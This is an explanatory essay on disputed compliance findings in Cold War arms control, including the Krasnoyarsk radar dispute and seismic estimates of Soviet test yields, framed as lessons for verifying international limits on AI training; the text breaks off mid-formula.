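# Disputed Compliance Findings in Cold War Arms Control and Their Lessons for AI Verification

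## How treaty compliance was judged during the Cold War

Between 1972 and 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a series of agreements limiting their nuclear forces, and both also belonged to wider treaties against chemical and biological weapons. Each government accused the other of cheating, often on ambiguous evidence such as a satellite photograph of a half-built radar, a seismic trace from a nuclear test, or encoded radio signals. The Soviet government eventually admitted one of the violations that the United States alleged, and the United States withdrew another of its charges. States that agreed to limit the training of powerful AI systems would have to judge one another's compliance in much the same way. The Cold War disputes are well documented and show how governments make such judgements, including the mistakes they make.

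### From monitoring to response

A compliance dispute develops in four steps. Monitoring means collecting data on what a party does, before anyone judges whether the treaty allows it. In verification, officials compare those data with the agreed rules. They then reach a compliance finding, an official judgement that the party has kept, has probably kept or has not kept an obligation. The last step is the political response, which may be a private question, a public accusation, a matching military step or withdrawal from the treaty.

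In the United States, intelligence agencies reported what the Soviet Union was doing, and policy-makers decided whether it amounted to a "violation", what to do about it and where to raise it. Sidney Graybeal, a former US commissioner on the US-Soviet body for compliance questions, described this division of responsibility at the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979).

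People could therefore agree about one step and disagree about the next. When the Soviet Union deployed a new missile, the SS-19, in the 1970s, the dispute was about the rule, not the data. American negotiators had unilaterally declared a line between "light" missiles and restricted "heavy" ones, and the Soviet side had never accepted it. Graybeal held that unilateral statements bind nobody. He recalled a questioner in Congress replying that the missile surely violated the agreement as the administration had presented it to Congress.

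Hafemeister, in *Presidential Report to the Congress*, recalls from his time at the State Department that six US agencies split three to three in 1987 over whether Soviet nuclear tests had probably exceeded the agreed limit. President Reagan broke the tie by charging a "likely" violation.

The word "violation" also covers very different conduct. *Technology and politics*, a chapter in a 1985 study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, lists six kinds: deliberate attempts to gain a forbidden military advantage, the use of loopholes, conflicting interpretations of a clause, steps that make verification harder, failures of control, and innocent activities that the other side misreads. Its example of a failure of control is that CIA researchers kept samples of biological toxins after President Nixon had ordered the toxins destroyed.

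### The agreements

The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty barred the United States and the Soviet Union from defending their whole territory against missiles, and a 1974 protocol limited each to one defended site. A large radar deep inside a country could help guide interceptors, so the treaty required new early-warning radars to be on the national periphery and face outward. According to the State Department's summary, each side would verify compliance by its own technical means and would not interfere with the other's means or deliberately conceal its activities.

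SALT II, the 1979 treaty from the second round of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, capped long-range missiles and bombers and allowed each side one new type of light intercontinental missile. It relied on the same technical means and barred each side from withholding missile-test data when doing so would impede verification. The United States never ratified it. The presidential report and fact sheet at the Reagan Library (1984) state that both countries had a legal duty until 1981 not to defeat the treaty's purpose, and that after Washington made clear it would not ratify, only a politically binding commitment remained. This was a public promise with no legal force, which both sides said they would honour.

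The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited the yield of underground nuclear weapon tests to 150 kilotons from March 1976. Yield is the energy that an explosion releases, measured here in kilotons of TNT equivalent. Since nobody could predict a yield exactly, the two sides agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations. This treaty too was observed without being ratified, but Krass (1985) points out in *Verification* that the exchange of geological and seismic data it provided for could not begin until ratification.

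The 1925 Geneva Protocol prohibits the first use of poison gas in war and the use of bacteriological methods of warfare. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans the development, production, possession and transfer of biological agents and toxins as weapons, but allows small quantities for protective and other peaceful purposes. Both treaties were in force for both countries, and neither provided for inspections or any other monitoring. According to SIPRI's *Verification*, other states were still promoting international machinery for the Convention in the early 1980s.

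### Each state its own judge

The United States and the Soviet Union each decided for itself whether the other had complied with a treaty, and no court or inspectorate had authority over them. Each analysed data it had collected by national technical means, which were its own satellites, seismic stations and other remote sensors. Podvig and Woolf (2019) write in *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control* that such assessments are almost always a matter of judgement, because the data, the treaty text or both may be unclear.

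The treaties protected national technical means without defining them. According to the American account that SIPRI reports, US officials feared that a list would expose sensitive systems and leave unlisted ones unprotected, while the Soviet government did not want to recognise American listening posts in third countries. Without a definition, it was unclear which kinds of eavesdropping a state had to tolerate.

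The two governments discussed their suspicions in the Standing Consultative Commission. The U.S. and Soviet governments' *Memorandum of Understanding* (1972) gave each side a commissioner, a deputy and staff. It required at least two sessions a year, normally in Geneva, and more if either commissioner asked. The commission could consider compliance questions and "related situations which may be considered ambiguous", so a government could ask about something odd without alleging a breach. The other side could choose whether to provide information in reply. The proceedings were private, and the commission could publish them only with the consent of both commissioners, though Graybeal told the senators that this gave it no veto over either government. The commission could not issue rulings, so it could settle a question only if the two delegations reached an understanding.

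The president decided which questions the United States would raise, and the first came up at a special session in early 1975. By September 1979 the United States had raised eight questions and the Soviet Union at least five. Graybeal thought four of the American questions were important and one of the Soviet questions was legitimate, a complaint about shelters over American Minuteman missile silos. He valued privacy because it let the two sides clear up an odd observation before outsiders concluded that the agreements were failing. He also wanted the Soviets to remain unsure how well American sensors worked, because he thought that uncertainty was among the best deterrents to cheating.

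Americans disagreed about whether the commission had succeeded. The Carter administration maintained in 1979 that, in each case, the Soviet Union had stopped the activity in question or later information had removed the concern. Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defense under Reagan, replied that Carter's officials had resolved their concerns by accepting violations, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol*. When a practice stops after a confidential conversation and nobody publishes a finding, outsiders cannot tell whether the two sides cleared up a misunderstanding or one side excused a violation.

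### The public reports and their grades

In January 1984 the Reagan administration presented its compliance findings to Congress and the public in a report that Congress had required in that year's arms control legislation. An interagency committee under the president's national security adviser had been working on compliance for about a year. The report covered seven issues, all of which the administration said it had already raised with the Soviet government without satisfaction. The administration issued a second report in February 1985, and the accompanying message (Reagan Library 1985) gives the revised grades.

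| Issue | January 1984 | February 1985 |
|---|---|---|
| Biological, toxin and chemical weapons | Violation | Violation |
| Notice of a 1981 military exercise (Helsinki Final Act) | Violation | Violation |
| Coded missile-test data (SALT II) | Violation | Violation |
| Rule on modernising existing missiles (SALT II) | Violation | Violation |
| Krasnoyarsk radar (ABM Treaty) | Almost certain violation | Violation |
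| Second new missile type, the SS-25 (SALT II) | Probable violation | Violation |
| Deployment of the SS-16 missile (SALT II) | Probable violation | Probable violation |
| Nuclear tests above 150 kilotons | Likely violation | Likely violation |
| Testing air-defence and ABM components together | – | Probable violation |
| Mobile ABM components | – | Ambiguous evidence |
| Reuse of dismantled missile sites (SALT I) | – | In compliance |

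The 1985 message added a violation of the 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty. Each finding in the 1984 fact sheet included a grade and the legal status of the obligation or commitment involved. For instance, the administration judged that Soviet encryption of test data breached a legal obligation before 1981 and a political commitment afterwards.

The fact sheet does not define its grades, which appear to express levels of confidence, or assign them numbers. It describes the evidence as "somewhat ambiguous" for both "probable" violations and "ambiguous" for the "likely" one, so it is unclear how far "likely" falls below "probable", if at all. Newspapers described the grades in their own terms. By March 1985 the Los Angeles Times was counting 14 charges, "rated as certain, probable, possible or questionable".

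Once the charges were public, officials disagreed about how to respond. Pentagon officials wanted "offsetting violations" by the United States. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency wanted old charges resolved before any new agreement, although its director, Kenneth Adelman, said that Soviet noncompliance had not yet harmed American security. The State Department wanted clearer treaty language. Critics objected to the publicity. The Federation of American Scientists' *Charges of Treaty Violations* (1984) argued that such complex issues needed hard private negotiation, and that it was "a tricky business" to charge a country with breaking treaties that the accuser had refused to ratify.

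Reagan held a harsher report by an outside advisory committee for ten months before sending it to Congress in October 1984 without formal endorsement, according to Time's *A report on arms infractions*. The private channel also stayed open, and the commission's spring 1985 session produced two signed understandings on measures to reduce the risk of nuclear war, as the Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Soviets Sign 2 Arms ‘Understandings’* reported. But the findings had begun to affect policy. In *National Security Decision Directive 260*, published in the State Department's documentary series, Reagan gave Soviet noncompliance as the main reason for ending American observance of the SALT limits in May 1986.

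A much later dispute suggests that the private channel was useful. Sokov (2025), in *Lessons Learned and Not Learned from Cold War Arms Control Negotiations*, argues that the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles collapsed in 2019 partly because the two governments did not make full use of a similar commission. They relied mainly on occasional meetings and public statements. He does not claim that the commission would have saved the treaty.

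### False alarms and missed violations

A compliance judgment can be wrong in two ways. A false alarm is a finding of violation against a party that complied. A missed violation is a finding of compliance, or no finding, when a party cheated. How often an alarm is right depends on how good the test is and how common cheating is.

Suppose that 5% of parties cheat, and that a test catches 90% of the cheats and wrongly flags 10% of the innocent. Among 1,000 parties there are 50 cheats, of whom the test flags 45, and 950 innocent parties, of whom it flags 95. That makes 140 alarms, of which 45 are correct:

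45 / (45 + 95) ≈ 0.32

About 32% of alarms are correct, even though the test is good by most standards, because innocent cases outnumber cases of cheating by 19 to 1.

If half of all parties are assumed to cheat, with the other assumptions unchanged, the same alarm is right 90% of the time. An official who took Soviet cheating for granted and a colleague who thought it rare could therefore reason correctly from the same seismic record and reach opposite findings. More data can narrow the gap. If a second test of the same quality makes its errors independently of the first, an alarm from both is right 81% of the time, even where only 5% of parties cheat. The second alarm adds little or nothing if the same flaw affects both tests.

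When officials lower the threshold for raising an alarm, they miss fewer violations but accuse more innocent parties. The right threshold depends partly on what kind of partner they think they have. Weissenberger (1991), in *Treaty Verification with an Uncertain Partner*, models a state unsure whether its partner is a violator, a complier or a "deterrable", whose conduct depends on the risk of detection. If some partners are deterrable, a better test can reduce the share of violators. O'Neill (1991), in *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence*, uses a simple model to show that a more ambiguous scheme can deter violations and avoid false alarms better than a less ambiguous one.

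### "Adequate" and "effective" verification

American governments of the 1970s based their standard for verification on the military consequences of cheating. Nixon used the phrase "adequately verifiable" in his instructions to the SALT negotiators, and in 1977 Congress wrote "adequate verification" into law. The Senate preferred "adequate" to the House's "effective" because it thought "adequate" was less ambiguous. In practice, a treaty met the standard if the United States would detect, in time to respond, any cheating that posed a significant military risk.

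Harold Brown, Carter's defense secretary, defended the standard by arguing that a cheater faced what he called a double bind, because any cheating large enough to matter would also be large enough to detect. The argument is persuasive for missile forces, since both sides already had so many missiles that a secret addition would have had to be very large to be useful.

The standard of adequate verification is harder to defend in public when the amount of undetected cheating it allows sounds alarming. SIPRI gives the example of a proposed halt to the production of nuclear explosive material. Proponents would have called the halt adequately verifiable if monitors could detect secret output above 10% of the American stockpile over ten years. Output below that limit would hardly affect the military balance, but it could be enough for at least 1,000 undetected bombs a year. Brown himself expected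 a president who accepted such a figure to see it on the front page of the New York Times.

Others rejected the military test altogether. Those whom SIPRI labels "legalistic" treated a treaty as a contract and wanted every breach pursued, however small, because they believed that tolerating small breaches would invite large ones. A more suspicious group worked from the maxim "We have never found anything that the Soviets have successfully hidden." The maxim is true by definition, so no evidence could count against it. It also shifts the burden of proof onto the accused, who would have to prove that no cheating exists anywhere. Soviet diplomats, by contrast, were concerned with how much inspection they would have to tolerate, and they objected to any system built on "total distrust".

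The Reagan administration replaced the standard of "adequate" verification with "effective" verification. Eugene Rostow, its first arms control director, kept the demand for timely detection of real threats and added that verification should make ambiguous situations less likely. The Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue* called the new standard more stringent and interpreted it as emphasizing on-site inspection. The change had a sound reason, since vague treaty language had caused many of the earlier disputes. But requiring monitors to catch every minor breach lowers the threshold for alarms, and SIPRI warned that this would inevitably produce more false alarms.

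The meanings of "adequate" and "effective" verification later grew closer. At the hearings on the intermediate-range missile treaty, the veteran negotiator Paul Nitze defined effective verification as the ability to detect any militarily significant violation in time to respond and deny the other side its benefit. This definition nearly matched the "adequate" standard of the 1970s. In 1992 Secretary of State James Baker repeated Nitze's definition, as Hafemeister notes, but added that the system should also reveal patterns of marginal violations that posed no immediate risk to American security.

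## The Krasnoyarsk radar, 1983–1989

The violation that the Soviet government eventually admitted was a radar in central Siberia. American intelligence analysts found it under construction in satellite photographs in July 1983, and Soviet diplomats denied for the next six years that it broke the ABM Treaty. Americans of nearly every political persuasion thought that it did, but they disagreed about why the Soviet Union was building it and how much it mattered. The most alarming answers turned out to be wrong.

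### Where the treaty allowed radars

Both governments recognised in 1972 that large radars would take longer to build than any other part of a missile defence, as Nitze and Timbie reminded Secretary of State George Shultz in their 1988 paper *Next Steps on Resolving Krasnoyarsk*. As long as one country had no such radars in its interior, the other could expect years of notice before a nationwide defence was ready.

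Early-warning radars complicated this scheme because both countries wanted them, and a powerful one could also help a missile defence. Article VI(b) therefore required new ones to be on the periphery of the country, facing outward. From there, a radar can detect approaching missiles but cannot track them to targets in the country behind it.

An agreed statement attached to the treaty limited where a state could put large phased-array radars. These radars steer their beams electronically instead of turning their antennas, so they can follow many objects at once. The statement covered those whose "potential", the average power in watts multiplied by the antenna area in square metres, exceeded three million. A state could put them at permitted missile-defence sites, at test ranges, or on the periphery as early-warning radars. Radars used for tracking objects in space or as national technical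 means were exempt and could go anywhere. The same radar in the same place could therefore be legal or illegal depending on its purpose.

### What the photographs could not settle

The new radar stood at Abalakovo, north of the city of Krasnoyarsk. The nearest border, with Mongolia, was about 740 kilometres away, and the radar faced north-east across some 4,000 kilometres of Soviet territory. Anyone with a satellite photograph could confirm this. By April 1987 *Jane's Defence Weekly* had published one from a Swedish commercial firm, as the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1987) reported. The radar was plainly illegal if it was for early warning, but the Soviet Union said it was for tracking spacecraft.

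The two governments first argued about the radar in the Standing Consultative Commission in the autumn of 1983. *Siberian radar facility called most serious ABM violation* (Gertz, 1985) described the exchange from a leaked secret report. The American commissioner, General Richard Ellis, asked the Soviet side to stop building until the two governments had resolved the question. His counterpart, Viktor Starodubov, called the charge "groundless" and said the radar would track the flights and landings of crewed Soviet spacecraft and help check that both countries kept their obligations in space.

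Photographs could not refute this claim, since a radar that can track satellites can also track warheads passing through space. Soviet engineers had combined the two jobs for years. According to Podvig's *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System* (2002), they had adapted their first early-warning radars from space-surveillance models, and a 1972 plan assigned the whole early-warning network to space tracking as well. The radar could therefore have done at least some of what Starodubov claimed. American analysts had to ask whether space tracking could explain why anyone would build this radar there.

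The radar's design suggested that it was meant for early warning. The transmitter and receiver stood in separate buildings, with faces angled to catch objects coming over the horizon, and they closely resembled a series of radars that Western analysts called Pechora. Soviet officials had identified other radars of this type as early-warning radars. The location also suggested early warning, because the existing and planned Pechora radars covered almost every approach to the Soviet Union, and the new one would close the main remaining gap, to the north-east. Ellis also argued that the radar could not serve the purpose Starodubov had given for it, because from that site, facing that way, it could not observe the launch, entry into orbit or landing of the crewed spacecraft then in use.

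The case was strong because the clues were largely independent. Misjudging the antenna, for example, would not have created the gap in Soviet radar coverage or made the buildings look like those at Pechora. Believing Starodubov meant accepting that the Soviet Union had used an early-warning design for a space-tracking radar, happened to point it at the gap in its early-warning network, and chosen a poor site for tracking its own spacecraft.

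Later evidence confirms the inference. Podvig found that the Soviet government approved the radar in September 1979 as part of a plan to modernise the early-warning network.

### Breach, battle manager and threat

American critics accused the Soviet Union of breaking the treaty, preparing to use the radar to run a nationwide missile defence, and endangering the United States by building the radar. The evidence was much stronger for some of these charges than for others.

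Hardly any American specialist disputed the breach. Arms Control Wonk's *Krasnoyarsk* (2019), by the analyst Michael Krepon, lists prominent supporters of arms control who rejected the Soviet explanation. Paul Warnke, Carter's chief arms control negotiator, told Congress at least twice that the radar was a violation. Robert McNamara, George Kennan, McGeorge Bundy and Gerard Smith, who had led the American team negotiating the treaty, said so in print. These men wanted to preserve the treaty and distrusted Reagan's arms control policy, so their agreement was more persuasive than another Pentagon statement. In 1987 the House voted unanimously, and the Senate overwhelmingly, to call the radar a violation.

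The second charge was that the radar was a "battle manager", which would track warheads precisely enough to direct interceptors at them and judge which interceptors had hit. The Defense Department favoured this view. Richard Perle said that radars of this kind were the foundation of any territorial defence. Twenty senators, among them Bob Dole, John McCain and Dan Quayle, made the fullest public case in a letter to Reagan in June 1988. They wrote that the radar would have about ten times the power of each radar the United States had planned in 1969 for its own nationwide defence. It stood near important missile fields, and Soviet planners had given up at least six minutes of warning by putting it so far inland. The senators thought this choice made sense only if the radar was not meant for warning.

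Intelligence analysts were less sure. Gordon (1986) reported two officials' statements to Congress in *C.I.A. Says New Radar in Siberia Is 'Potentially Quite Vulnerable'*. Lawrence Gershwin, who oversaw intelligence on strategic weapons, said that the radar could pass tracking data to other radars that would guide interceptors, but that this did not mean the Soviet Union intended to build a nationwide defence. Robert Gates, then the CIA's deputy director for intelligence, wrote that analysts disagreed about how suitable such radars were for battle management. They were large, fixed and open to direct attack, and nuclear explosions in the atmosphere could blind them.

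The radar's frequency strengthened these doubts. Pechora radars operated at roughly 150 megahertz, less than a tenth of the frequency of modern battle-management radars. Low frequencies suit long-range detection, but they give less accurate tracks and are more vulnerable to blackout from nuclear blasts.

The CIA had also found a better explanation for the lost six minutes. *The Glasnost tours* (Hoffman, 2010) summarises an agency report of June 1986, which concluded that the radar would close a gap in early warning and that Soviet planners had put it in the wrong place so that it would be near transport and save money. The government had held the correct explanation for two years when the senators wrote their letter, but the agency did not declassify the report until 2000.

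Podvig's account of the gap helps explain the Soviet choice. The only American missiles that could exploit it were on submarines in the Pacific, and they were not suited to destroying Soviet nuclear forces in a first strike, so a few extra minutes of warning from that direction were probably worth little to the Soviet General Staff. The senators assumed that Soviet planners would value those minutes as highly as the senators did.

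The third charge concerned military importance, which could be judged by the radar's capability or by its effect on warning time. Harold Brown, Carter's defence secretary, was judging capability when he said in 1985 that it was an early-warning radar in the wrong place and no great threat. Shultz was more concerned with the warning that the treaty gave each side. He considered the radar more than a technical violation because a large radar already standing in the interior would shorten the time the Soviet Union needed to complete a nationwide defence. The two positions are compatible. But the strength of Shultz's argument depends on how much of a defence's work the radar could do, and the evidence suggests that it could have passed on rough tracking data and little more.

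In a smaller dispute, the United States charged a violation over a matter of little military importance. In 1987 parts of two dismantled missile-defence radars turned up near an electronics plant at Gomel, in Soviet Byelorussia, where the treaty did not allow such radars. Soviet officials offered an inspection that the treaty did not require, but Washington publicly charged a violation before its inspectors visited. The inspectors found the parts disassembled. The administration maintained that the parts' presence at Gomel was itself a breach, though it told Congress that the matter was minor. Sidney Graybeal, the former American commissioner, compared the situation to taking a radar from a test range back to the factory and leaving it there in pieces. The Soviet Union destroyed the parts in the winter of 1988–89.

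### The visit of September 1987

Soviet secrecy had kept both sides from testing their claims on site. Yevgeny Velikhov, a physicist close to Mikhail Gorbachev, thought the secrecy was also harming the Soviet Union. In February 1987 he proposed letting Americans see a laser site at Sary Shagan, in Kazakhstan, which the Pentagon had portrayed as able to attack satellites. According to Hoffman, Communist Party staff objected that visitors would quickly see how old the equipment was, and the leadership refused. The Pentagon had exaggerated the site's capabilities, but Soviet officials would not rebut the claim because the truth was embarrassing.

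Seven months later Velikhov obtained permission for a visit to Krasnoyarsk. In early September he took members of Congress there, along with journalists and Thomas Cochran of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group. The visitors took more than a thousand photographs and an hour of video, and nobody interfered.

The delegation found two shoddily built shells, years from operation. Most floors had ordinary windows. The buildings relied on outside power and had no protection against the blast or electromagnetic pulse of a nuclear explosion. Planners who expected the radar to direct a defence during a nuclear war would hardly have built it that way. Anthony Battista, a technical expert with the delegation, concluded that it would have been an early-warning radar, and a poor one.

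The Americans learned almost nothing new about the breach from the visit. Shultz later said it had only confirmed that the Soviet Union was building a large phased-array radar there. The visit was valuable as evidence against the battle-manager theory, because it showed the quality of the construction and the lack of shielding far better than satellites could. The Los Angeles Times editorial *Puzzle at Krasnoyarsk* suggested that the tour might be a way to acknowledge a mistake without saying anything. The senators nevertheless repeated the more serious charge nine months later.

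On 23 October 1987 Gorbachev told Shultz that the Soviet Union would stop construction for a year. Shultz replied that the United States would accept nothing short of dismantlement.

### Thule, Fylingdales and the "broad" interpretation

The Soviet government had its own complaint, about American early-warning radars at Thule in Greenland and Fylingdales Moor in England. The treaty allowed the radars that were already there in 1972, but in July 1983 the US Air Force ordered a large phased-array radar for Thule, which entered service in 1987, and it later ordered another for Fylingdales. Soviet delegates objected privately soon after Ellis raised Krasnoyarsk, and their government made the objection public in 1985. That October it offered to stop work at Krasnoyarsk if the United States gave up both new radars.

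Washington answered that it was modernising permitted radars. The Soviet negotiator Viktor Karpov replied that five radars had stood at the two sites in 1972, none of them a phased array. He said the United States could have put the new ones in Connecticut, but not in Greenland or England.

Karpov had a serious case. The treaty did not expressly restrict modernisation, but it restricted new large phased-array radars, and neither site was on the edge of American territory. The Air Force had told Congress in 1980 that it had decided against phased arrays at the two sites, partly because of possible conflict with the treaty. Smith, the chief American negotiator, and two other members of his delegation concluded that the new radars were probable violations. When asked to rate the radars from 0 for full compliance to 100 for the clearest violation, one of the three, the legal adviser John Rhinelander,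 put Thule at about 60 and Fylingdales at about 70. Graybeal, who had also been on the delegation, defended both radars.

In any case, Thule and Fylingdales were so far from the United States that they could have contributed little to its defence. Americans who excused Thule as harmless could have said much the same of Krasnoyarsk. If they called Krasnoyarsk a grave threat because it broke the rule on location, they would have had to worry about Thule too.

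A larger dispute about the treaty's meaning worsened the quarrel over the radar. In March 1983, a few months before the discovery at Krasnoyarsk, Reagan had called for a nationwide missile defence, which became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI). This conflicted with Article V of the treaty, which prohibited both countries from developing, testing or deploying space-based missile defences. In October 1985 the administration announced a "broad" interpretation, under which the ban on development and testing covered only the technology of 1972. This interpretation depended on Article II, which defined a missile-defence system as "currently consisting of" interceptors, launchers and radars. Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser, read this list as exhaustive, so that space-based lasers fell outside Article V. Defenders of the traditional interpretation read it as a set of examples.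 Every senior American negotiator agreed with them except Nitze, who had also held the traditional view until that autumn.

Podvig (2000), in *A History of the ABM Treaty in Russia*, argues that the traditional interpretation eventually prevailed more because of the US Senate than because of Soviet protests. Senators objected to a president changing a treaty's meaning without their consent, and in 1987 Congress barred tests that went beyond the traditional limits.

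Both governments used the radar in this argument. An internal memorandum in the CIA's *Unclassified Statement on Soviet Strategic Defense* complained that when Reagan used Soviet missile-defence work to justify SDI in an October 1986 speech, he did little more than cite Krasnoyarsk. Soviet negotiators repeatedly offered to give up the radar if Washington would accept the traditional interpretation or promise not to leave the treaty. Because the radar had bargaining value, neither government could treat it purely as a question of fact.

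### Private knowledge and public offers

Soviet officials knew well before 1989 that the Americans were right. In a note dated 24 December 1986, Vitaly Katayev, a specialist on the Communist Party's Central Committee staff, wrote that the radar "indeed contradicts" Article VI(b), because its antenna faced the interior to cover missiles from the north-east. He added that Soviet representatives had given the Americans many explanations about space tracking, which the Americans disputed. The National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, has published a translation of the note.

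A year later six senior officials, including Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze, the defence minister and the head of the KGB, signed a paper on how to handle the dispute. *Considerations on issues relating to "violations" of the ABM Treaty* (National Security Archive) proposed that both countries mothball their disputed radars and drop their claims. The Soviet Union could also extend its halt in construction if the United States took similar steps in Britain and agreed to talks. The officials suggested dismantling the equipment only as "a measure of last resort", and only if both countries promised not to withdraw from the treaty for ten years. They dismissed "all other" American accusations as false, but did not say that about the accusation over Krasnoyarsk.

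In July 1988 Karpov publicly offered to dismantle the radar's equipment if the United States adhered to the traditional interpretation. The Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility* reported that he still described the radar as a device for tracking "space objects".

Reagan's advisers were meanwhile debating whether to call the radar a "material breach", the term in international law for the violation of a provision essential to a treaty's object or purpose. Such a breach can entitle the other party to suspend all or part of the treaty. Colin Powell presented the arguments to the president in *Handling the Krasnoyarsk Radar Issue*. All the agencies agreed that the limits on large radars were essential to the treaty, and most thought the breach was material because the construction already completed had reduced the warning time. Supporters of a declaration argued that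 if the administration would not act on such a clear case, no later administration would act on a less clear one.

The opponents pointed out that no agency wanted to suspend any part of the treaty. They argued that a declaration with no response might look weak, and that it might also convince Congress that the administration was preparing to abandon the treaty and provoke legislation to stop it. Reagan never made the declaration. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note*, he wrote in his diary two days before leaving office that he regarded the radar as a serious breach but that there was no time to change the label. His administration instead threatened to sign no further strategic arms agreement until the Soviet Union had dealt with the radar.

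In September 1988 Gorbachev proposed turning the site into an international centre for space research. Shevardnadze pressed the idea on Shultz later that month, and the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* records the exchange. Shevardnadze asked why anyone would destroy an expensive building that scientists from many countries could use. He said the Soviet Union would remove any parts found to be inconsistent with the treaty. Shultz asked whether the radar would still be there. He would accept a scientific centre on the site, but not a phased-array radar under scientific management, because the Soviet Union could convert it back.

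Shevardnadze came closest to an admission when he asked Shultz to imagine that the Soviet side had violated the treaty, then offered to dismantle the radar once other issues were settled. He also proposed that Soviet experts visit Thule, in Greenland, and promised to drop the complaint if they found no violation. Shultz refused, telling him that "what you see is not as important as what we say." An inspection could not have settled the question, because both governments knew what stood at Thule and disagreed about whether the treaty allowed it. But refusing the visit looked bad while the United States was demanding openness about Siberia.

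After the meeting, Nitze and Timbie turned Shultz's position into two tests. The site must have no early-warning capability, and whatever remained must not shorten the time needed to build an illegal radar there. The tests required the Soviet Union to destroy both antennas and the two buildings that held them, but it could keep the power supply and support structures. Nitze and Timbie also noticed that Article VI(b) did not mention phased arrays. This mattered because Karpov had suggested replacing the transmitter's antenna with a parabolic dish, and some dish radars could also give early warning.

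Late in 1988, a Soviet expert named Sidorov was still telling American officials in Geneva that six features of the radar prevented it from giving early warning. He estimated that modifying it for that purpose would take at least three years, according to the State Department's *Telegram From the Mission in Geneva to the Department of State*. Katayev had conceded the opposite almost two years before. It is unclear whether Sidorov knew this, but his testimony shows that a technical briefing is worth little when the government providing it has a position to protect.

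That October the Soviet government transferred the site to its Academy of Sciences, again without conceding a violation. A West European ambassador told the Los Angeles Times (*Soviet Academy Gets Disputed Radar Post*) that the dispute had become a matter of "face", with the Americans determined to extract an admission and the Russians just as determined not to give one.

### The admission

At a meeting in Wyoming in September 1989, Shevardnadze told the new secretary of state, James Baker, that the Soviet Union would dismantle the whole radar without conditions. On 23 October he told the Soviet parliament that the radar, "as big as an Egyptian pyramid", had openly violated the treaty. He said the leadership had taken some time to learn the whole truth about a station built "at the wrong place". The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Switch Stance, Admit Treaty Violation* interpreted his remarks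 as implying that the military had misled civilian leaders.

Hoffman calls this account dubious because Shevardnadze had signed the paper on bargaining tactics two years earlier. That paper does not explicitly call the radar illegal, and there is no evidence that Shevardnadze had read Katayev's note. He may well have known little when he became foreign minister in 1985. But by November 1987 he had signed a plan to trade the radar away, and by then the delay was due more to bargaining than to ignorance.

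Shevardnadze told Baker that the Soviet Union had chosen the illegal site for convenience and to save money. Two former Soviet arms control experts, Aleksandr Savel'yev and Nikolay Detinov, gave a fuller account in a 1995 book that Krepon quotes on Arms Control Wonk. They wrote that a legal site, such as Norilsk in the far north, had severe weather and nothing to support construction. After much internal debate, Defence Minister Dmitri Ustinov and the General Staff chose Krasnoyarsk, mainly because it was cheaper. Insiders have reason to prefer an innocent explanation, but the CIA had independently reached the same one in 1986.

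Soviet planners knowingly broke the treaty because they judged the legal alternative too expensive. American analysts who started from the usual picture of cheating, in which a state breaks a treaty to gain a military advantage, correctly identified the violation but misread the motive.

By 1989 Gorbachev wanted a treaty on strategic arms, and Washington had made the radar's destruction a condition. He and Shevardnadze had not made the original decision, so they could admit it as somebody else's mistake, and Shevardnadze used the speech to argue that parliament should have a say in such decisions. The 1987 visit had already made it public that the building was unfinished and unimpressive, so there was little left to keep secret. Soviet negotiators also stopped insisting that the two governments settle the meaning of the ABM Treaty before signing a strategic arms agreement, which made the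 radar much less useful in bargaining.

The United States probably also helped by staying in the ABM Treaty while it kept up its demand for six years, with support from both parties in Congress. If it had withdrawn, as some in the administration wanted, the Soviet Union would have had no treaty to save by tearing down the radar.

Shevardnadze argued that the admission had given his country the legal and moral right to a clear answer about the radars in Greenland and England. In February 1990 the United States agreed to let Soviet experts visit both, though it never conceded that they were illegal. The gap in Soviet early warning remained for years. The United States withdrew from the ABM Treaty in 2002. *Early warning*, a survey of the Russian network on the website Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces, lists a newer early-warning radar as operating in 2026 at Yeniseysk, in the same part of Siberia.

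## Soviet nuclear test yields and the 150-kiloton limit

Unlike the Krasnoyarsk dispute, which was about the purpose of a radar that both governments could see, the dispute over nuclear tests was about a measurement. Both governments agreed on the 150-kiloton limit, but American seismologists had to estimate the size of explosions in Soviet Central Asia from vibrations that had crossed thousands of kilometres of rock. The Reagan administration relied on such estimates when it accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations. The accusation was very probably a false alarm, and it arose mainly from a single correction that American officials had set too low in 1977.

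### From ground motion to kilotons

Seismic stations all over the world can detect an underground explosion of 150 kilotons. Estimating its yield takes two steps. Seismologists first measure its magnitude, a logarithmic scale of how strongly the ground moved, which they adjust for distance and average over many stations. One extra unit of magnitude means waves ten times as large. For Soviet tests they mostly used P waves, which travel through the body of the Earth much as sound travels through air. They then convert the magnitude into a yield with a formula fitted to earlier explosions of known size:

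magnitude = A + B × log(yield) + bias correction

The constants A and B come from past tests, and the bias correction allows for differences in the rock beneath test sites. Van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*, explain that the American formula came from US explosions in Nevada and French ones in the Sahara. The US government kept its own values of A and B secret.

Nevada is an unusual place to calibrate such a formula because the region is geologically young, and the hot rock deep beneath the test site absorbs much of a P wave's energy. The main Soviet site, in eastern Kazakhstan, lies on old, cold, solid rock that transmits the waves well. The same bomb therefore produces larger P waves in Kazakhstan than in Nevada, and applying the Nevada formula to a Soviet test without a correction will overestimate its yield. The Americans saw this effect on their own territory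 in 1965, when they exploded an 80-kiloton device, LONGSHOT, on an Alaskan island and the Nevada formula gave a yield of 300 kilotons.

The seismologist Lynn Sykes later published a formula for the Kazakh site, which makes it possible to work out the size of the error. Sykes (1991), in *Yields of Underground Nuclear Explosions at Azgir and Shagan River, USSR*, gives the relation

mb = 4.483 + 0.787 log Y

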